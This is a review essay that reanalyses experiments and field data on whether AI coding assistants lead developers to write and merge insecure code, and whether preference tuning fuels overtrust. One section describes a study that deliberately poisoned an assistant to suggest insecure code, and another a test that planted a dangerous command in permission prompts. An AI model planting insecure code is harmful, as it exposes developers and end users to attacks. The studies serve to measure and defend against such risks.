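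For the database task, Perry and colleagues report that 36% of participants with Codex wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it (p = 0.041). The 7% figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown counts 21% of the control group's answers as insecure, and for this task it defines "insecure" as open to SQL injection. The reported p-value matches one vulnerable control answer out of 14. If the correct count is three out of 14, or 21%, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

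The overall result is also less certain than the paper's abstract suggests, which says that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code. Because testing five tasks raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers applied a correction that required the smallest p-value to be below 0.01. The smallest was 0.018, for encryption, so no single task showed a significant difference. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that access to Codex reduced the odds of a secure answer by 47% (p = 0.056), with a 95% confidence interval from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase. Codex most likely made the code less secure, but an experiment with 14 people in its control group can't establish that alone.

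### Trials that found no clear harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked students to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C over two weeks. Half received autocomplete suggestions from code-cushman-001, a faster Codex model. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 produced code to analyse.

The study used a non-inferiority test, because no experiment can show that the assistant made no difference. The method comes from medicine, where it is used to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. Here the limit was 10%, so if students without the assistant wrote 100 severe weaknesses in a given amount of code, the test would check whether the data rule out more than 110 for students with it. The data ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06),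 although the average rate of severe weaknesses was up to 22% lower with the assistant.

Sandoval's 2026 retrospective, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result. C programs contain so many memory errors, with or without an assistant, that these shared errors can hide a difference between the groups. Sandoval adds that the result could reverse for a web application, where injection and login flaws matter more.

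In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, mostly graduate students, each write two C programs, one with Copilot and one without. One program signed users in and the other processed a file of transactions. The researchers told participants to write secure code and gave them an hour for each program. They scored the code by the share of possible weaknesses it avoided.

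On the easier sign-in program, the median score was 82% with or without Copilot. On the transactions program, it was 54% with Copilot and 42% without. Neither program showed a significant difference (p = 0.44 and 0.36). Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps with harder problems because people who are struggling stop thinking about security, whereas Copilot's output doesn't change. That is plausible, but the data hardly support it. Among the 17 people who finished both programs, eight did better with Copilot and nine without it.

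The experiment by Jost and colleagues is much larger and used a newer assistant. Freelance developers had two days to build part of a Python web application where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security, then checked whether each program avoided five kinds of weakness. The average score out of five was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version.

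The three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.077), and neither did the paid Gemini and no-AI groups after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065). Still, a large harm from using Gemini looks unlikely on this task. In the main regression, the 95% confidence interval for free Gemini runs from 12% lower to 93% higher odds of avoiding a weakness, and the interval for paid Gemini includes only higher odds.

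Most of the apparent benefit came from lower rates of two weaknesses, insecure password storage and SQL injection. Of the programs written without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p ≈ 0.006). SQL injection appeared in 21% of the programs written without AI, 7% of those written with free Gemini and 14% of those written with paid Gemini. More than 90% of the programs in every group failed to check that a request really came from the user, which left them open to cross-site request forgery.

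One developer changed the way Gemini had written a parameterised query, thinking it was wrong, then discovered that it had been correct. Another found that the code in Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text. Developers who had been programming for longer wrote more secure code. The paper gives two different figures for the size of this effect, but it was significant either way.

The main problem is that Jost and colleagues removed people after assigning them to groups. Of the 189 developers assigned, they excluded seven from the group without AI for using it anyway, and 14 from the free group and nine from the paid group for using no AI or the wrong one. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if everyone stays in them. Developers who abandoned free Gemini may have been particularly skilled, or particularly dissatisfied with its answers, so excluding them could bias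 the comparison in either direction. The security analysis then dropped programs that did not work, which removed 12 people from the free group but only three from the paid group. The researchers also relied on participants to report which tools they had used.

### More working code, and more weaknesses with it

Assistants help people finish more code, so the number of weaknesses can grow even when the rate stays the same. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, the two groups were almost equal in size. The assisted students produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe weaknesses, while the unassisted students produced 139, with 290.

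The comparison also depends on whether weaknesses are counted per function or per line of code. The assisted students had 2.21 severe weaknesses per function, compared with 2.09 for the unassisted students, but fewer per line, partly because they wrote more lines. Wordier code therefore looks safer on the per-line measure, which the researchers used for their main test, even if each function is just as easy to attack.

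Mousavi and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern when their 44 professionals each did two Java tasks, one with Copilot (then running on GPT-4o) and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other used OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Gmail inbox without knowing the password. Everyone finished the connection task. On the OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code (91%), compared with 10 of the 22 without it (45%). The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

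None of the programs was fully secure. On the connection task, nobody in either group checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, and nearly everyone allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol. On the OAuth task, every program left out several standard protections. The few differences between the groups slightly favoured Copilot. For example, two developers sent login data over an unencrypted connection, both without Copilot.

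Copilot therefore doubled the number of working OAuth programs, all of them insecure. Whether this counts as harm depends on what would have happened without Copilot. An employer whose developer failed would probably have found someone else to write the program, and that person might have made the same mistakes. A hobbyist might have given up and never connected an insecure program to a real inbox.

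The result is also weak evidence on whether Copilot makes code less secure, because the unassisted code had almost no room to get worse. The score counts only fully secure programs, so it cannot fall below zero. Counting individual mistakes is more informative, but most of the mistakes appeared in all or nearly all of the programs.

### Developers who receive insecure suggestions on purpose

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained an assistant to suggest insecure code and tested it with professional developers. In an ordinary trial, it is hard to tell how often developers would keep an insecure suggestion, since the assistant may not offer one. The 30 participants came from three companies and had ten years of experience on average, and 12 were security experts. Ten used a tool that wrote whole pieces of code from a description,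 ten used one that completed the line they were typing, and ten had no tool. The participants didn't know that the suggestions were insecure or that the study was about security.

Developers whose tool wrote whole pieces of code accepted the insecure suggestion in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. These percentages are fairly direct estimates of the chance that developers keep insecure code without fixing it, the second factor in the formula, but each comes from only ten people. Between 70% and 100% of these developers' programs were vulnerable, compared with 30% to 80% in the group using line completion.

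Both tools ran on the same model, so its training can't explain the gap. A tool that supplies a complete answer gives the developer fewer decisions to make than one that fills in the next few words. Eight of the ten members of the line-completion group wrote a database query open to SQL injection, but only three did so by accepting the tool's suggestion. The other five wrote the flaw themselves.

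Developers' stated trust in a tool may not predict how much insecure code they accept from it. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 24 full-time developers, of whom 18 said they always or often trusted line completion and three said the same of tools that write whole pieces of code. In the lab, developers accepted more insecure code from tools that write whole pieces than from line completion. The survey and the lab study involved different people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

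*Beware EviLLM* (2026) uses a similar design. The researchers tampered with ChatGPT's answers while 21 participants worked on two coding tasks. Such experiments can show whether people notice planted flaws, but not how often an ordinary assistant introduces flaws.

### Confidence in the finished code

Perry and colleagues found that on all five tasks, people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. The answers from people with Codex were less secure on four of the five tasks, so this is the main experimental evidence that assistants cause overconfidence. One participant wasn't sure whether an encryption key had to be a prime number, and decided to trust the assistant and test the code later.

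Some of the paper's most striking examples come from very few participants. Those who wrote insecure encryption code with Codex rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who wrote insecure code without it, but the second average comes from only two people. On the signing task, participants with Codex who wrote insecure code rated their trust in it about 3.5 on average, compared with 1.0 for those who wrote secure code, but only one person did the latter. The consistency of the results across tasks is better evidence than any of these averages.

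The link between distrust and security could also have two explanations. Distrust may lead people to check answers more carefully, or people who know more about security may both distrust the assistant and write better code. Data on participants' edits don't settle which explanation is right. Perry and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the most similar Codex output and found that 87% of secure answers involved significant edits, while insecure answers ranged from almost unchanged to heavily rewritten. Editing therefore seems to have been nearly necessary for a secure answer, but not sufficient.

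Participants without security experience copied 25% of Codex's outputs on the database task, while those with experience copied 7%. In Asare and colleagues' study, where most people were using Copilot for the first time, participants accepted 84% of its suggestions and later edited about 20% of those. They accepted suggestions at almost the same rate on the easy and the hard program.

Later studies are less clear about confidence. On the harder program in Asare and colleagues' study, people with Copilot were more confident in the security of their code, but their code also scored somewhat higher, so the extra confidence may have been justified. The same may be true in Jost and colleagues' study, where developers' average rating of their own code's security rose from 5.23 without AI to 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, and their actual scores rose in the same order. Neither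 result suggests that AI widened the gap between how secure developers believed their code was and how secure it actually was.

All the code in Mousavi and colleagues' study was insecure, so any developer who thought theirs was secure was wrong. On the OAuth task, 77% of developers with Copilot agreed that they had solved the task securely, compared with 64% of those without it. On the connection task, these percentages were reversed. Across both tasks, only three of the 44 developers with Copilot and eight of the 44 without it disagreed. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these judgements. Most developers overestimated the security of their code even without Copilot, so an assistant can add to overconfidence only among people who would otherwise have had doubts.

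### Why the results differ

The table puts the six experiments together. A dash means that no comparison is available.

| Study | Model | Preference tuning | Effect on security | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex (code-davinci-002) | None | Less secure on four of five tasks; pooled p = 0.056 | Higher on all five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex (code-cushman-001) | Not confirmed | Severe weaknesses per line at most 10% higher in code that compiled | — |
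| Asare and colleagues | Copilot, based on Codex | Not confirmed | No significant difference | Higher on the harder program |
| Oh and colleagues | CodeGen, trained to suggest insecure code | None | Less secure with the tool that wrote whole pieces of code | — |
| Jost and colleagues | Free and paid Gemini | Very likely | No significant difference; trend in favour of paid Gemini | Slightly higher ratings |
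| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot, running on GPT-4o | Yes | No fully secure programs in either condition | No significant difference |

The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. An assistant can do well where common code already contains the safe method, as with password storage in a modern web framework. It does worse where security requires an extra step that the program can run without, such as resolving a file path before checking it. Mousavi and colleagues saw this difference within one task. Most developers' programs correctly rejected false certificates because Java does so by default, but none checked the server's name, which the developers had to program themselves.

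The programming language matters for a similar reason. Both studies that used only C found no clear effect, and C was also the only language in which Perry and colleagues found no sign of harm. Codex was worse at C than at Python, so people had less reason to copy its answers. Memory errors were also common in everyone's code, which made any difference harder to see.

The participants and their instructions also differed. Most participants in the three early Codex studies were students, whereas the later studies recruited professionals, who may be better at spotting a bad answer. But experience did not protect the professionals in Oh and colleagues' study, the only one in which the researchers concealed their interest in security. In the studies of Perry, Asare, Jost and Mousavi, participants knew that security mattered. Even then, only two of Mousavi and colleagues' 44 participants deliberately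 raised security in their requests to Copilot, and only 1% of the requests to Codex in Perry and colleagues' study mentioned it. In everyday work, where nobody tells developers that security is being tested, both groups would probably do worse, and it is unclear whose results would decline more.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Asare and colleagues' study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect, and its results are compatible with the assistant either improving or worsening security. Perry and colleagues' and Jost and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile, because their estimates point in opposite directions and their confidence intervals barely overlap. But Perry and colleagues counted answers that were secure as a whole, while Jost and colleagues counted how many of five weaknesses a program avoided.

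None of the six experiments focuses on an agent. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed developers who thought aloud while working with Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a command window. This method can show which security decisions developers notice, but measuring the agent's effect would require a comparison with developers working without it. The results from autocomplete and chat may not apply to agents. When an agent has already built and tested a program, the developer doesn't have to add missing lines or fix errors, and so has fewer reasons to read the code.

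### Whether the early models had preference tuning

If overconfidence came mainly from preference tuning, it should be weak or absent when developers use a model without such tuning. Perry and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. It used code-davinci-002, which a copy of OpenAI's *Model index for researchers* on the Chinese website cfanz.cn lists as a base model suited to pure code completion. OpenAI describes such models as "not trained with instruction following" on its page for another base model, *davinci-002*.

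In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants often had to write the beginning of a function and let Codex continue it, and a request for C could easily produce code in another language. The paper contrasts Codex with ChatGPT, which had additionally been trained with RLHF, and suggests using the RLHF stage to collect feedback on security.

It is less certain whether the models in the other two Codex studies had preference tuning. The model index entry for code-davinci-002 doesn't establish how OpenAI trained code-cushman-001. Asare and colleagues describe Codex as a version of GPT-3 with further training, which could mean training on code alone. They used it through Copilot, and GitHub's early focus on acceptance rates might have affected which suggestions people saw even if the model had no preference tuning.

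The clearest finding of overconfidence comes from a study of Codex, which had no preference tuning. Codex didn't praise participants' designs or agree with their theories, and it wasn't trained to write reassuring explanations. Participants may have become more confident because they quickly had code that ran, or because they used Codex instead of doing a search that would have warned them of a problem. In Oh and colleagues' study, professionals also kept most of the insecure code they received from a model trained without human preferences.

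This is good evidence that preference tuning isn't necessary for either problem. It doesn't rule out an effect from tuning, since a tuned assistant could make people even more confident. To test for that effect, an experiment would have to show that a tuned assistant makes the problem worse than an untuned one does, because people may trust both too much.

Repeating Perry and colleagues' tasks with three models that OpenAI once had would have come much closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning than any of the six experiments, although OpenAI may also have changed the training data between models. According to the same model index, OpenAI built text-davinci-002 by further training code-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored highest. It then trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with RLHF.

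### Why early and late studies cannot isolate tuning

The early and later studies are not a reliable comparison of untuned and tuned models, although their SQL injection results would favour tuning. With Codex, 36% of participants wrote vulnerable code, while with Gemini the figures were 7% and 14%. The assisted group did worse than the control group in Perry and colleagues' study but better in Jost and colleagues' study.

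But Gemini is also a much newer model than Codex and learned from more data, and Google may also have trained it to pass tests or avoid known security flaws. The developers in the Gemini study were mostly freelancers working in Python, which they had advertised as a skill. Some in the Codex study used JavaScript, which they barely knew, and one said this was why they trusted the assistant. Any of these differences could lower the rate of SQL injection, even if preference tuning had no effect.

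The interfaces also differed. Codex appeared in a separate panel with adjustable settings, and participants who changed the setting that controlled the variety of its answers wrote more secure code on most tasks. Gemini answered in a chat window. Oh and colleagues found a large difference between two interfaces to the same model, so a different interface could hide an effect of tuning or be mistaken for one.

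The control groups also differ between studies. Asare and colleagues had participants write one program without Copilot, which most of them had never used before the study. In Jost and colleagues' later study, all but one of the 159 participants commonly used some AI tool, and 34 of the 47 in the analysed control group said they would have liked its help. Working without a tool they were used to may have made their code worse than it would have been a few years earlier. An assistant can then look better even if neither the assistant nor the way people use it has improved.

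## What developers accept, edit and check in daily work

Participants in most of the experiments knew that security mattered, and the researchers had chosen tasks with known security pitfalls. At work, developers decide for themselves what to check. Usage logs cover far more people than any experiment, but they contain little information about security.

### What a log records

Suppose an assistant suggests the string-built query for the student table, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. The product logs both events and may later check how many of the accepted characters are still in the file. If an agent wrote the code, the log may also show which commands the developer approved. GitHub then records the pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone must merge into the project.

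The parameterised query would produce the same record of events. Each event brings the code closer to the finished program, but none shows whether anyone checked it for security weaknesses.

A high acceptance rate can result from good code or careless review. For example, two teams might each accept 90 of 100 suggestions. Team A's assistant wrote 10 insecure suggestions, and the team rejected all of them. Team B's assistant wrote 50, and the team rejected 10 and accepted 40. To tell the teams apart, someone would have to test the suggestions for security weaknesses, including the rejected ones.

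Edits and retention are also ambiguous. A developer may edit a suggestion only to rename a variable, and an unnoticed weakness stays in the file as long as good code does.

The older acceptance figures come from autocomplete. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bakal and colleagues in which developers at one company accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions on average. Satisfaction was 72%, so developers could reject two-thirds of suggestions and still like the tool. The paper also cites a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which acceptance tracked how productive people felt more closely than any other usage measure the researchers chose. Developers can also feel productive when a query runs right away but is insecure.

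These rates depend heavily on the setting. Asare and colleagues' participants, most of them new to Copilot, accepted 84% of its suggestions. Cursor reported a 2.28% rise in how often its agent's edits stayed in the codebase, but that figure compares two versions of one product and doesn't measure how much code developers keep overall.

### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company suspects that many people approve them without reading. But most of the commands are probably harmless, so a developer who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

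Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Developers are evidently willing to object when they consider a whole task, but they may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem rather than because it is unsafe.

A test with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, perhaps because testers tired of the prompts or because those who click quickly see more of them.

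Developers at work might be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also benefits if manual approval looks poor, because it published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

The test used commands, so its results may not apply to flaws in code. In Braz and colleagues' study, reviewing was the whole task, and 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts other work that the developer usually wants to get back to.

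Many developers have turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

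On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In those sessions, the fact that a command ran is usually not evidence that a person approved it. The developer's main chance to stop a security weakness is then to review the finished code.

### Merging agents' pull requests

Two studies of such reviews draw on the same collection of 33,596 pull requests, which five agents wrote for GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, mostly in 2025. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the collection for security keywords, checked the matches by hand and kept 1,293 security-related requests. Of the requests that were no longer open, projects had merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The median review time was 3.9 hours for security-related requests and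 under seven minutes for the rest. Reviewers left an average of 2.5 comments on security-related requests and 1.0 on the others.

This looks like extra caution about security, but most of the gap in merge rates disappears when Siddiq and colleagues compare requests with descriptions of similar length, their stand-in for size:

| Length of description | Security-related requests merged | Other requests merged |
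|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All lengths | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three-quarters of the security-related requests had long descriptions, and only in that group did projects merge them significantly less often.

The mix of agents also affects the overall gap in merge rates. OpenAI's current agent, which shares the name Codex with the older model, wrote 65% of all requests but only about 22% of the security-related ones. Projects merged about 86% of its requests, whether or not they were security-related. If the other requests had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security-related ones, the overall gap would have been roughly four percentage points instead of 15.8.

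Much of the speed also comes from Codex, whose requests unrelated to security had a median review time of about one minute. A minute is too short to read most changes, although the developer who assigned the task may have read the code before opening the request. Review times also measure attention poorly, because a request can wait overnight for a reviewer who then spends thirty seconds on it.

In the same repositories, projects merged 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests and 61.5% of the agents'. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security work. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the change, which explained most of the gap among the agents' own requests. Siddiq and colleagues also cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues that found a smaller difference across all kinds of work, where projects accepted 83.8% of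 Claude Code's requests and 91.0% of people's.

None of these figures shows whether reviewers turned away the insecure changes. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closer. They selected 675 security-related requests from the same collection and ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one security warning. The paper gives percentages for each agent and outcome, which work out to these totals:

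| | Merged | Rejected | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change added a warning | 51 | 29 | 24 |
| Change added no warning | 303 | 190 | 78 |

Where projects had reached a decision, they merged 64% of the changes that added a warning and 61% of those that did not. The 64% is a rough field estimate of the chance that developers keep insecure code, the second factor in the formula. If reviewers were good at spotting these flaws, the merge rate for changes that added a warning should be clearly lower than the rate for the others.

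With only 80 such decisions, though, a real difference of up to about nine points in the expected direction could have gone undetected. Changes that added a warning also stayed open more often (23% versus 14%), so some reviewers may have hesitated over them. A Semgrep warning also may not be a real vulnerability. The most common type, 36% of the warnings, concerned text-matching patterns that can become very slow, and a reviewer might reasonably judge such a pattern harmless.

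Rabbi and colleagues found that many rejections had more to do with inactivity or missing tests. The submitter's record of earlier merged requests strongly predicted acceptance.

The researchers also classified the messages attached to each set of changes by whether they explained both what had changed and why. Projects accepted 45.6% of the changes with full explanations and 58.0% of those without. The gap is partly due to Codex, which explained little and had most of its work accepted. For Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor, a full explanation made almost no difference to acceptance. Such messages are only one way for an assistant to sound convincing, but these results give no sign that they easily won reviewers over.

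### Weaknesses in committed code

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files from GitHub that were explicitly attributed to an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 92% of cases. They found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of the files. However, developers had used AI to write documentation in 39% of the files. If none of those contained a weakness, about 20% of the remaining files would have one, compared with 12% of all the files.

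Both percentages are far below the failure rates in the security benchmarks. Benchmark designers choose tasks in which a programmer can make a security mistake, while many ordinary files offer no chance to make one, so the percentages could be lower even if developers didn't remove most of the flaws before committing the code. Nobody can tell how much developers' checking contributed without seeing the suggestions they rejected.

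*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) across 1,643 repositories. Security problems made up 4.7% of the issues it found, and untidy or hard-to-maintain code made up 89.3%. The 4.7% is a share of issues, so it doesn't show how much AI-written code is insecure.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to identify AI-written code in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories. Developers used AI mainly for tests, documentation and routine code, and wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration themselves. Where review was shallow, defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files. Careful review may have caused the difference, but projects that review carefully probably also maintain their code better in other ways.

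Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how its researchers identify published vulnerabilities that were introduced with AI tools. They find the change that fixed a vulnerability and trace the faulty lines to the commit that introduced them. They then look for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming it as co-author. Finally, they use a language model to assess whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

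Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 cases from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. The researchers scanned 46,831 security advisories, so the cases make up about 0.17% of them. But the method could examine only the 24% of advisories that had a fix to trace, and the cases make up about 0.7% of those.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the project team calls this count a lower bound and estimates that the true number is five to ten times as high. One source of the undercount is OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 300 advisories. Zhao says it appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of the AI tools are gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

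Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The rise may reflect more developers using tools that label their output as AI-written, rather than AI-written code getting worse. OpenClaw alone accounted for over a quarter of the 74 cases confirmed when Zhao spoke. Nobody knows how much AI-written code the affected projects contained, so the count can't show whether that code is more or less vulnerable than code written by people.

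### The tenfold rise in security findings

Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, reports in *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) that AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month by June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024.

These are monthly totals, with no rate per line, commit or developer. If developers were committing ten times as much AI-written code by June, the total would have risen tenfold even if the code was no less secure. The "4x" in the title means that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as colleagues without them, so it doesn't show how much commits grew from month to month.

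Apiiro counted findings from its own analysis software, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They included outdated or risky dependencies, exposed passwords and keys, and badly configured cloud services. The sample is also unclear. Apiiro refers to "Fortune 50 enterprises", while SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories.

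The figure is easy to confuse with an earlier one, also from Apiiro. *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025) reported a tenfold increase in APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) that lacked authorisation and input checks. The later post ends by advertising an Apiiro product for finding and fixing the problems the post describes.

In Apiiro's one comparison between developers with and without assistants, those with assistants exposed certain keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud nearly twice as often. The post doesn't define "often". If it means per developer, the developers with assistants exposed fewer keys per commit, because they made three to four times as many commits, but their employer would still have had more leaked keys to deal with.

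### Whether distrust protects developers

One objection to the suspected chain is that developers already distrust AI assistants, so a more convincing assistant could do little damage. There is good evidence that developers distrust them. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and reviewed 190 Reddit posts and comments. Most interviewees doubted that the assistants' suggestions were secure or even correct. The paper also cites a survey by the security company Snyk in which 56.4% of respondents called insecure suggestions common.

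Almost all the interviewees said they read the suggested code. Many then ran it and fixed what didn't work, and about half also relied on colleagues to review it. But most cared more about whether the code worked than whether it was secure, and one said they didn't check security at all. Another said that the short functions they generated raised no security concerns. However, the string-built student query is insecure even though it is only one line long, and it would pass a check of whether it works.

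The interviewees were also unusually security-minded. On a questionnaire about their confidence in writing secure software, they averaged 55.4 points, compared with 24.1 for an earlier sample of freelancers. Klemmer and colleagues add that interviewees may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check. Some interviewees complained that assistants sound confident even when they are wrong. Preference tuning might encourage this behaviour, but the interviews can't show the cause.

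In *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet the paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request (another passage reports that 12 did not), even though they had just discussed it.

Only two engineers found security problems that the task description hadn't mentioned. One saw that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a risk the engineer hadn't considered. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who found these problems.

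The paper also concludes that participants trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, but the evidence for this is weaker. Thirteen of the 14 participants did only one task, and every task involved a security issue, so the sessions can't show whether the same person would check more carefully when more was at stake. Several said they review code more strictly if it is going into a real product. One was satisfied with the result in the study but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

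The objection is therefore partly right, since developers who rate their trust at 5 out of 10 don't trust an assistant uncritically, and this may limit how far tuning can increase overtrust. But their distrust mostly leads them to look for code that fails. If training removes the visible bugs and leaves the security flaws, developers can keep more insecure code without trusting the assistant more.

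### Comparing logs before and after a change in tuning

The published comparisons by Cursor and GitHub come closest to showing how tuning affects acceptance at work. Cursor's retrained autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The rate could have risen simply because the model stopped showing suggestions that people would have declined.

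GitHub measured the 26.5% rise in acceptance by comparing two finished models, which may differ in more than their response to developers' preferences. Neither company's figures separate secure suggestions from insecure ones.

A company could get a better comparison by running the experiment outlined in the first section on its own users, with two versions of a model that differ only in preference training. Both versions would need the same rule for when to show a suggestion, because different rules would change what people see and distort the acceptance rates. The company would then scan every suggestion for security weaknesses, including the rejected ones, and calculate separate acceptance rates for secure and insecure code. It would also have to follow the accepted code for weeks or months, since a developer may fix a flaw long after accepting the suggestion.

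If acceptance rose equally for secure and insecure suggestions, the tuned version might simply be more useful, although more weaknesses could still end up in programs. A larger rise for insecure suggestions would be more worrying, but researchers would still have to compare flaws that are equally hard to see before concluding that the assistant had become more persuasive.

A large company could easily collect enough data. If tuning raised the acceptance of insecure suggestions from 30% to 32%, researchers would need about 8,400 insecure suggestions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one suggestion in a hundred contained a weakness that a scanner could find, that would take 840,000 suggestions per version, or several times more if many of them went to the same people. Cursor's autocomplete handles far more requests than that every day.

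## Changes to tools and working practice

Development teams can try to keep insecure code out of their programs without knowing how much preference tuning contributes to it. They can change how an assistant presents its code, what developers ask it for, and who or what checks the result. Most of these measures aim to lower the second factor in the formula, the chance that developers leave insecure code unfixed. Instructions to the model and automatic repairs affect the first factor, because they change the code before the developer decides whether to keep it.

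Many studies of these changes measure speed, trust or correctness instead of security. Developers who work faster or trust the assistant less may still leave the same vulnerabilities in their code.

### Making developers choose

An ordinary assistant shows one finished piece of code and hides the options that the model came close to choosing. *HiLDe* describes an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that shows some of them. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. HiLDe uses these probabilities in five steps:

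1. The code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes a completion, and HiLDe records the most probable alternatives at each point.
2. For each alternative, the model writes out how the rest of the line would read.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, explains the difference, labels it significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance from 0 to 1.
4. HiLDe combines these scores with the model's uncertainty and highlights the few places where the choice matters most.
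5. If the developer picks an alternative, the model writes ten versions of the remaining code, and HiLDe keeps the one closest to the original.

For example, the model may suggest storing passwords with SHA-256, which is so fast that a thief with a copy of the database can test huge numbers of guesses. The developer can click on the highlighted function to see a list of options, each with a short comment. The list includes MD5, which is worse, and scrypt, which is deliberately slow.

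Sixteen students and two professional engineers tried HiLDe. All of them used AI assistants at least a few times a week, but rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5 on average. Each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with a comparison assistant, which ran on the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code without explanations. The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code. They did not tell participants to focus on security, but asked them for code they would feel comfortable publishing.

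Participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the comparison assistant (p = 0.01). The model sometimes wrote secure code by chance, so the researchers also counted deliberate repairs and found about 30 with HiLDe and 12 with the other assistant. The roughly 18 extra repairs could account for most of the difference of 22 vulnerabilities across all participants.

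HiLDe's main drawback was the extra time it took. Participants spent an average of 76 seconds before accepting one of its suggestions, compared with 36 seconds for the other assistant. Tasks took about 30% longer with HiLDe, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Participants reported similar mental effort with both assistants.

The paper's text reports higher trust in AI-generated code with HiLDe, but its averages show lower trust (3.39 against 3.72). Participants' confidence in their own solutions hardly differed, so HiLDe seems to have made the code more secure without making people noticeably less sure of it.

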